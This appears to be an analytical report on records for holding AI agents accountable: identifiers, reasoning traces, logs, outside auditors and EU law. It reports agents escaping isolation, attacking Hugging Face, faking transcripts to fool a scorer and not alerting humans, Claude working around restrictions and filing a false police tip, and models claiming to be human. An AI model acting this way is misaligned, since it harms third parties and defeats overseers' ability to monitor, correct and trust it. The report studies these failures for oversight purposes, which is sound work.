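Newer additions address some of these weaknesses. NIST describes one that makes the sender prove they hold a key, so that a thief can't use a stolen token without it. Another, still in development, would pass information about the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents. Work on credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user is at an early stage.

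### Whether models admit to being AI

Where no technical label exists, people may have to rely on the agent to tell them what it is. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) treats such disclosure as a behaviour of the model, which researchers can test.

In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, Diep (2025) gave sixteen models professional personas and found that following instructions can take priority over admitting to being AI. Wynne tested eight flagship models in 2026 for *Is This a Bot?*, and all eight concealed that they were AI when the operator told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it.

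The wording of the question might matter too. Earlier tests mostly used questions that researchers or machines had written, such as "Are you a robot?". For *RealityTest* (2026), the AI Security Institute asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would check whether they were talking to a machine, and collected 3,152 questions in five languages. The benchmark counts evasive answers separately from clear admissions and false claims to be human, which is sensible because an evasive answer gives an unsure person little information.

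Wynne's results are a good reason not to rely on the model for identification. The deployer's software can sign every request regardless of what the model writes, and a model with no access to the private key can't sign as somebody else.

### Hard cases

A person who runs a downloaded model at home has no deployer to sign requests, but could sign them personally, since anyone with a website can publish a key. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which creates security certificates for websites automatically. Such a service would help honest hobbyists, but a fraudster could leave requests unsigned or move to a new web address whenever the old one got a bad reputation. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed their method for operators who want websites to recognise them.

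An agent can also work through its owner's browser. If Ruth let an agent on her laptop use a window where she was already logged in to the airline, the airline would see her account but no sign of an agent. It would have the name of a responsible person but couldn't tell whether she or the agent had acted. NIST warns that shared credentials let agents impersonate users and make it harder to hold anyone to an action they deny. Ruth could blame the agent for a purchase she had made herself, or be blamed for one the agent had made without her knowledge. NIST wants agents to have their own credentials, tied to the user's identity, but accepts that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

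Sub-agents are hard to trace once several companies are involved. In the scam-call scenario from *IDs for AI Systems*, an agent creates sub-agents through different deployers, and each sub-agent's identifier links back to the original agent, so police can trace one call to the user behind all the calls. But a user could break these links by copying text from one instance to another by hand. A user could also write a program that combines the outputs of two companies' agents, and neither company could tell that a new agent existed.

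Signatures don't yet solve this problem. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent fetches a page through a browser that another company runs, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a later document.

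Some operators keep their agents anonymous on purpose, and may have good reasons to. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system for websites that want to limit automated traffic without identifying each visitor. The operator first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks, for example, that the operator is a real company. The agent can then give a website a zero-knowledge proof that the anchor approved it, which reveals nothing else about the agent. The proof includes a code that stays the same for that website during a set period, so the agent can't claim a second allowance of requests by proving its approval again.

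The website can limit each agent's requests, but it can't block a particular agent or link two of its visits. Rescorla and Barnes accept that their system can't support audits of an agent's behaviour. The anchor couldn't help after a fraud either, because it can't match a visit to the customer it approved. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for reading public web pages. For purchases, it seems better to use an intermediary that keeps the customer's name confidential but can release it, since the airline might need to recover its money.

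### Refusing service to unidentified agents

Operators have little reason to identify their agents if unidentified ones get the same service. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require identifiers for some services, and that websites could limit how many requests an agent makes without one. They compare this with HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

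The comparison with HTTPS is weak because a browser can easily tell whether a site uses HTTPS, but a site that receives an unsigned request can't tell whether it came from an agent or a person. To refuse unidentified agents, the site has to detect them, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes CAPTCHAs, the usual tests for telling people from software, as unreliable. Suppose the airline's detector wrongly flags 1% of people and the site has 200,000 human visitors a day. It would turn away 2,000 people a day, while an agent that imitated a person well enough would get in. The rule would block honest operators who hadn't set up signing more reliably than it would block fraudsters.

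Better service for identified agents might persuade more operators to sign. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", separate entrances to a website with simpler pages and higher request limits. A site could also close this entrance during an attack without shutting out people. But agents need these channels less as they get better at using ordinary web pages, and Chan and colleagues warned that efforts to encourage their use may need to come soon.

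A strict signing rule would shut out people who run their own models, or force them to use a large deployer, unless signing was easy for them. It could also exclude researchers and whistleblowers who need anonymity. The IETF group's charter states that new authentication methods can burden both websites and the operators of automated software, and it commits the group to avoid creating bottlenecks.

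*IDs for AI Systems* recommends a narrower requirement, under which agents would need an identifier only for activities with large effects, such as contacting people or moving significant sums of money. Unidentified agents could still use services, perhaps with lower limits. This is probably the best compromise available, but a requirement based on payment size has the same weakness as the £250 rule, because an agent that split a fare to avoid a manager's approval could do the same to avoid identifying itself.

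## How the records performed in the incidents of 2026

The largest test of these records so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The METR investigation was by two of its researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

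The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found each other on a message board they had improvised inside a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of them ran an internal research model OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

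### Warnings at OpenAI before the breach

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. Agents in training began leaving requests for each other in the package store on 12 May. By about 26 May, an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board or what it meant. Agents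 set up a new message board the day after testing resumed.

The responders on 27 June had good enough logs to work out what the agents were doing. More records would probably not have changed the outcome, because the mistake was letting the run continue.

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed reasoning traces, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the research model, and that agents had increasingly shared things with one another that they shouldn't have. Some had received a reward for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI had these traces while the training was under way but recognised the pattern only in hindsight.

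### How investigators traced the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The first confirmed leak of confidential data from its servers was on 11 July, and by 13 July the company had locked the intruders out. KQED reports that it did this alone, days before OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face was also lucky that a large share of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

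Hugging Face's logs were good evidence of what had happened on its servers but poor evidence of who had done it. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reported that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,600 hacking actions and attributed them to two agents. METR's figure of about 700 agents is far more reliable because it comes from the agents' own transcripts. The agents shared stolen credentials and sent requests through common relays, which would have made them hard for Hugging Face to tell apart. Its count of two also matches the number of models involved.

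The account names in the logs were misleading because the agents had logged in with credentials that uninvolved Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Signed requests would not have helped much either, since the agents were avoiding the channels where OpenAI could have added a signature.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

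The connection came from a separate alarm. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems, which turned out to come from agents in another ExploitGym run. Responders then examined an outside storage account that agents had been using, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in its files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the internet address of OpenAI's package store.

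That address was the closest thing to an agent identifier in the case, although nobody had designed it as one. Hugging Face might eventually have traced it to OpenAI without help. OpenAI took nine days from the first leak to recognise its own agents, and did so only after comparing its records with Hugging Face's.

### What the reasoning traces added

The obvious explanation for the attack, based on the logs, was that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes it as an attempt to steal solutions, and OpenAI's technical report gives a similar account.

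METR had the raw traces and reached a different conclusion. The agents on the message board had already found a way to work out the answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

METR used AI models to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. The models classified 97 of the agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When the models had to pick one main motive for each agent, they picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These percentages are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail and the two motives are hard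 to separate.

The agents worried about a scorer that would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An action log could hardly have revealed this mistaken belief, yet knowing about it matters for prevention. A developer that thought the agents attacked to find answers might secure the answers better, but these agents would still have had a reason to attack.

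The traces also showed that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did. An investigator with only the logs could have seen that no agent alerted a human, but not that a few had considered it.

Even with full access, the investigators could not always tell what the agents meant in their reasoning traces, so they marked parts of their paraphrases as uncertain. They might have learned less from a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra, which writes shorter traces.

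### False entries in the transcripts

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, they put a lot of effort into falsifying them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked a tool call. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and METR can't rule out more careful ones, which would have been harder to detect.

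OpenAI's report gives a different account, stating that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's account is more convincing because it describes particular false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be right if OpenAI meant a different set of logs.

A hash chain would not have exposed these fakes, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. Comparing the entries with a record the agents could not control, such as a network log, would have been a better check.

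The agents did not try to falsify their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR is unsure why. One possible explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, so the agents may have learned to write them without regard to who reads them. If so, keeping graders away from the traces had a practical benefit here. An investigator would normally trust an action log over an agent's own account, but in these transcripts the reasoning was sometimes more reliable, because the agents openly discussed their fakes in it.

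### How METR coped with the volume

METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would total 2.6 billion tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 72 years to read them. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for AI models to read the same text in about seven minutes.

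The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They ran twelve searches across the whole set, each for a different kind of behaviour, and then read selected passages themselves.

Using agents for the analysis introduced errors. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, and the investigators could check only some of it.

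Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have. METR did notice that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's write-up did not make the deception clear. The investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case. It replied that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

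Hugging Face's security team also tried to use AI models to investigate, but the models refused to analyse the attack. METR ran into similar safety filters at first, and OpenAI switched them off. A victim investigating alone may not be able to get a developer to do this.

Another concern was whether the records were complete. METR began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack, though OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, 93 were traced to the exact action and six more to a likely agent.

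METR learned of the successful fakes only after it had this larger set. If it had stopped after its second visit, its report would have missed one of its most important findings.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. OpenAI said it could not recover the times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. In a check against about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Most estimates were good enough to establish the order of events, but they would have been unnecessary if the log had included a time field.

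The agents' names did not reliably identify them, even to one another. They chose their own names on the message board, and METR at first mistook one, PHASEONE, for a stage of a project. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unintended action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Nineteen published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one recipient appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR could not be confident that a name usually belonged to a single agent until it could match messages to transcripts.

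Some uncertainty is likely to remain. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the messages, but cannot rule it out. The investigators also could not question the research model or rerun it under different conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution to contain the model, but it removed one of the better ways to test why an agent acted as it did.

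### OpenAI's replay and the September event

OpenAI was not running certain monitors on these evaluations in July. Diario TI reports that the company has since extended them to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as Astra. Checks that use little compute examine a model's activations and pick out cases for a second model to review. An investigating agent can then go through the full history. For sensitive work, the system also compares the transcript with network logs.

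On 29 October, OpenAI published the result of replaying July's recorded activity through this new system. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached any outside service.

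The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also expanded the system in response to this incident, so its designers knew what to look for. A replay of an incident they had never studied would be more convincing.

To judge the replay, an outsider would also need to know how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged that week.

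The 30-hour figure also depends on which events count as the escape and the breach. In OpenAI's August timeline, agents first reached a public website after the rebuild at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's server first returned confidential data.

A replay can't show how people would have responded. Staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and testing continued after both. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and on-call staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The new rule addresses the earlier mistake more directly than a faster monitor does, but replaying the records can't test whether staff will follow it or how the agents would react to an interruption.

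A live event in September is therefore better evidence. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the model was still running. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen its security. In July, by contrast, OpenAI did not discover that the agents might have attacked Hugging Face until 12 days after they first contacted an outside website.

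One success doesn't show how often the system works. OpenAI can report only the escapes it knows about, and an escape that its monitors missed might never be discovered.

### The AI Security Institute and Anthropic

In July 2026, agents behaved in unsanctioned ways during the UK AI Security Institute's cyber testing. METR cites the institute's report as evidence that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. Unlike Hugging Face, the institute did not have to work out whose agents were involved, because it was running the test.

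Anthropic's case involved less damage but a longer delay. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the company reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

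In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026) cover the incident.

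Hugging Face noticed its intruders because they were doing obvious damage. A single false tip looks much like any other bad tip, so the police had little reason to investigate it, and it was discovered only because Anthropic read its own records. An identifier would have been more useful to the police than to Hugging Face. If Anthropic had provided the agent's internet access, it could have signed the agent's requests, and the police would have known whom to call on the day the tip arrived.

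The table compares the cases for which the part played by each record is reasonably clear.

| Incident | Reasoning trace | Action log | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, seen from OpenAI | Present; not read in time; decisive on motive | Present, with some false entries; early alerts did not stop the runs; decisive in linking the two cases | Known for its own runs; not connected to the attack until 20 July |
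| Hugging Face intrusion, seen from Hugging Face | None | Present; read in time to lock out the remaining agents; decisive on what happened to its servers | None; stolen accounts misled, but a server address helped |
| September escape at OpenAI | Present; monitors flagged the run within 15 minutes | Present; monitored together with the trace, so neither was clearly decisive | Not needed |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Probably available to Anthropic; no warning in time | Some record survived at Anthropic; found about two months late | Apparently none that the police could use |

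## Who outside the developer gets to see the records

The records that the Philadelphia police and Hugging Face lacked did exist, but in each case the agent's developer decided who could see them.

### What customers get instead of the raw trace

Paying customers can read less of Claude's reasoning than they once could. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

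Anthropic tells customers in its current documentation that they never see the raw chain of thought. Each block of reasoning has one field for a summary and another for a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full text. The customer's software sends the signature back unchanged in later requests during the same conversation. A setting controls whether customers receive the summary. For Claude Mythos Preview, the default is "omitted", according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, so customers get a summary only if they ask for one.

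In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on McCanna's computer and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. Anthropic holds the decryption key, and McCanna reports that getting the full text requires an enterprise agreement. If the software company behind Ruth's booking agent hadn't noticed a default like this and had left it unchanged, its log would contain a block it couldn't read. The block would still have some value as evidence, because an auditor who watched the developer decrypt it could be fairly sure that nobody had rewritten the trace since the developer sent it.

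OpenAI's customers also get a summary and an encrypted block. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which OpenAI wrote for the older o3 and o4-mini models, gives safety as the reason for the summaries. OpenAI's current guide, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, also lets customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. Lower settings save money by using fewer tokens, but they may also leave an investigator less to read. Google adopted a similar design for Gemini in 2025, with summaries for the reader and encrypted signatures for the model.

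Anyone who runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model family, can read its raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how software should pass it on, and notes that the models OpenAI hosts won't offer this for now. A hobbyist running gpt-oss can read more of an agent's reasoning than a bank that pays for Astra. This gives outsiders little, because the hobbyist may have the only copy of that reasoning.

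### Why developers withhold raw traces

The commercial reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Raw traces give a competitor much better material for teaching a model to reason than answers alone, because they also include the failed attempts and corrections.

Traces can also contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A model asked about a poison might work through the chemistry in its chain of thought and then refuse to answer, so publishing the trace would reveal what the model had withheld. Davies and Bearman accept both reasons for caution as legitimate.

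Trade secrets are another concern, particularly those about a model's architecture. Outsiders need some architectural details to judge whether a model depends on its written reasoning, but Anthropic has warned that sharing these details carries a high risk of accidental leaks.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, it gave another reason for hiding the chain of thought from users. It didn't want to train the chain of thought to be polite or to follow company policy, because it wanted the text to stay useful for monitoring, and it didn't want to show users the untrained text. Hiding traces from the public may therefore help to keep them an accurate record of the model's reasoning. If customers could read every trace, a developer would be under pressure to make the traces presentable, and penalising embarrassing remarks can teach a model to conceal them.

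These arguments are good ones against showing raw traces to everyone, but much weaker against showing them to an investigator who signs a confidentiality agreement, promises not to train on the text and reads it on the developer's own machines. Davies and Bearman therefore want access only for qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside a developer. Ruth's software company would be a harder case. It has a legitimate interest in what its agent was doing, but it makes thousands of requests a day, and a developer can't easily tell an honest customer from one collecting traces for a competitor.

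### The disclosure audit by Davies and Bearman

Developers can also publish measurements of their traces without publishing the traces. Davies and Bearman tried to choose the most useful measurements, then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported by mid-October 2026.

The 21 initial candidates came from research papers, developers' disclosures and other sources. Each was scored from 1 to 5 on five scales: how much it would reveal about monitorability, whether a validated method existed, whether an outsider could verify the result, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers were to adopt it. The table lists eight of the 21.

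| Candidate | Informative | Method exists | Verifiable | Easy to collect | Realistic | Total | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access to raw traces | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 22 | Yes |
| Architecture details | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 17 | Yes, together with access |
| Legibility score | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 18 | Yes |
| Paraphrasing test for hidden messages | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | Yes, with two other faithfulness tests |
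| Monitor's detection rate in tests | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 19 | Yes |
| Real incidents that got past a monitor | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 18 | No |
| Gain in detection from reading the trace | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 16 | Yes |
| Optimization pressure on the trace | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | No |

Davies and Bearman wanted an indicator for each of the five conditions that monitoring a chain of thought depends on, so they didn't choose by total score alone. Their five indicators are access (including architecture), legibility, faithfulness, detection and uplift, which is their term for the gain from reading the trace. They included uplift, with 16 points, over real incidents, with 18.

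Some choices were close. Real incidents scored one point lower than the detection rate because they lacked a validated method, though a regulator might reasonably prefer to know about real failures. One author assigned the scores, another reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates. Only the scores of 1 and 5 were defined, so the authors advise against reading much into narrow gaps.

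Optimization pressure is a more serious omission. Davies and Bearman call it the best-documented cause of models hiding their reasoning. They give it full marks for informativeness but a 1 for verifiability, because outsiders can't check it. That is a sensible reason to leave it off a list of public disclosures, but the omission means a developer could report all five indicators without mentioning that its graders had been reading the traces.

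The audit rated all three developers as fully disclosing uplift and partially disclosing everything else, but what they report varies a good deal.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces for selected outside investigators | Would generally seek to share architecture if highly relevant to a risk assessment | May grant raw traces for a specific assurance purpose |
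| Legibility | Some evidence, by its own definition | Some evidence, by its own definition | A score close to the proposed one |
| Faithfulness | Its own tests, which found a decline in some situations for GPT-6 Astra | A score for unfaithful thinking, part of an automated audit | Separate research papers, but no systematic reporting in safety reports |
| Detection | Average rates in ordinary conditions, separate scores for adversarial ones | Several adversarial datasets, and tests of stealthy sabotage | Sabotage tests, a version using its own code, and traps for the model |
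| Uplift | Actions only, trace only, and both | With and without the trace, on one sabotage test | Actions only, trace only, and both |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible, because each has been reported by at least one company. That is a little generous, because companies have only partly disclosed four of the five, which doesn't show that they could report those four in full.

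Readers can't use the published figures to rank the companies, because the tasks, definitions and metrics all differ. Suppose one developer's monitor catches 50% of sabotage attempts from actions alone and 80% with the trace, while another's goes from 85% to 95% on an easier test. The trace adds 30 percentage points for the first developer and 10 for the second. But it cuts the first monitor's misses by 60%, from 50% of attempts to 20%, and the second's by 67%, from 15% to 5%, so each company could truthfully claim the bigger improvement.

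Even a single developer's results can depend on details of the test, such as the prompt. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview controlled its chain of thought better than Claude Mythos 5.1 with the standard prompt, but Mythos 5.1 did slightly better when each model got the prompt that worked best. Outsiders can't rerun most of these tests because the developers keep the test sets and settings private.

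Independent tests could eventually solve this. METR has built a benchmark for monitoring, and Harry Mayne and colleagues tested the faithfulness of 18 frontier models from outside. Davies and Bearman want evaluators with deeper access to repeat the whole audit. They also hoped that disclosure would make it embarrassing for a company to let monitorability decline. The first real test of that hope was discouraging. OpenAI frankly reported Astra's decline in monitorability, attracted a lot of criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

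### Precedents for outside access

Some outsiders have read raw traces. The developers in METR's pilot risk assessment, published in May 2026, shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR on agreed terms. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion went further because it used traces from a real incident. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI at first gave the investigators only two days on site, then invited them back twice.

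Other arrangements have given outsiders access to models, but not necessarily to their reasoning traces. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside laboratories secure access to early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through the model's development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Testers with this sort of access can run a model and study what it does, but the access doesn't show them what the model has already done elsewhere.

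In September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the AI research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' activations.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
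| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some staff | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, the monitors | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
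| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Nothing outside the approved list |
| Goodfire | Models' activations during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's part looks the most useful for oversight. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Records of the model's attempts presumably include its reasoning, so METR should be able to compare what the monitors flagged with the failures in the records.

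Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has unusually detailed rules about publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo regards the right to describe its own limits as essential, and this right does protect readers, because they will at least learn where the evidence was incomplete.

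Critics compared all this with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

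Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz thought the assessors were well chosen and was glad the scheme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but agreed that it fell short of the promise. That seems right. METR's own standard, set out in October, was access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

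### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Conversations with staff matter because an outsider can only ask for records it knows exist. METR learned of the successful faked tool calls in the Hugging Face case only after OpenAI searched further and supplied more transcripts.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation, and he and Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

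The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI told Wang it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

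All three suspected that the reasons given for their dismissals were pretexts. Korbak and Balesni connected the dismissals to their campaign to keep models' reasoning monitorable. The three wrote in an open letter that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source of The Information's report on Astra's architecture.

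OpenAI rejected this account. In its 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. According to KJZZ, the company also said all three had broken its policies more than once. OpenAI said it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations on outside assessors and monitorability. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not explain more specifically what the researchers had done.

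The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. But the effect on outside evaluators depends less on the true reason than on what the remaining staff believe. An employee who sees METR's main contact lose his job over his communications with METR, with no public account of what he did wrong, has good reason to say less to the next evaluator. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, considered those rules an important early test. A precise rule, even if strict, would probably do less harm than a vague one.

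California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives such employees limited protection. It forbids retaliation against safety staff who reasonably believe they are reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with the power to act on them, but doesn't list private evaluators such as METR.

### What the law requires

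The EU's AI Act imposes the widest legal duty to keep records of what an AI system does, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer. Article 21 lets an authority demand the logs from the provider if it gives its reasons.

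The Act calls the organisation that uses a system the "deployer", so in Ruth's case the software company would be the provider and her employer the deployer. Neither would have obligations under these articles. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that agents aren't automatically high-risk and that the classification depends mostly on intended use. The listed high-risk areas include recruitment and education, but not booking flights.

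The EU's duties for high-risk AI would cover a hiring agent, but only from 2 December 2027. In June 2026, the EU postponed the duties to that date for systems in the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. If a company deletes its logs after six months and an investigation into biased hiring opens after a year, half of that year's decisions will have no record.

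Reasoning traces could also fall outside these rules. Article 12 refers to events and doesn't mention a model's reasoning. Providers and deployers are required to keep logs only if the logs are under their control, and the company that sells the hiring agent may have only summaries and encrypted blocks from the model's developer.

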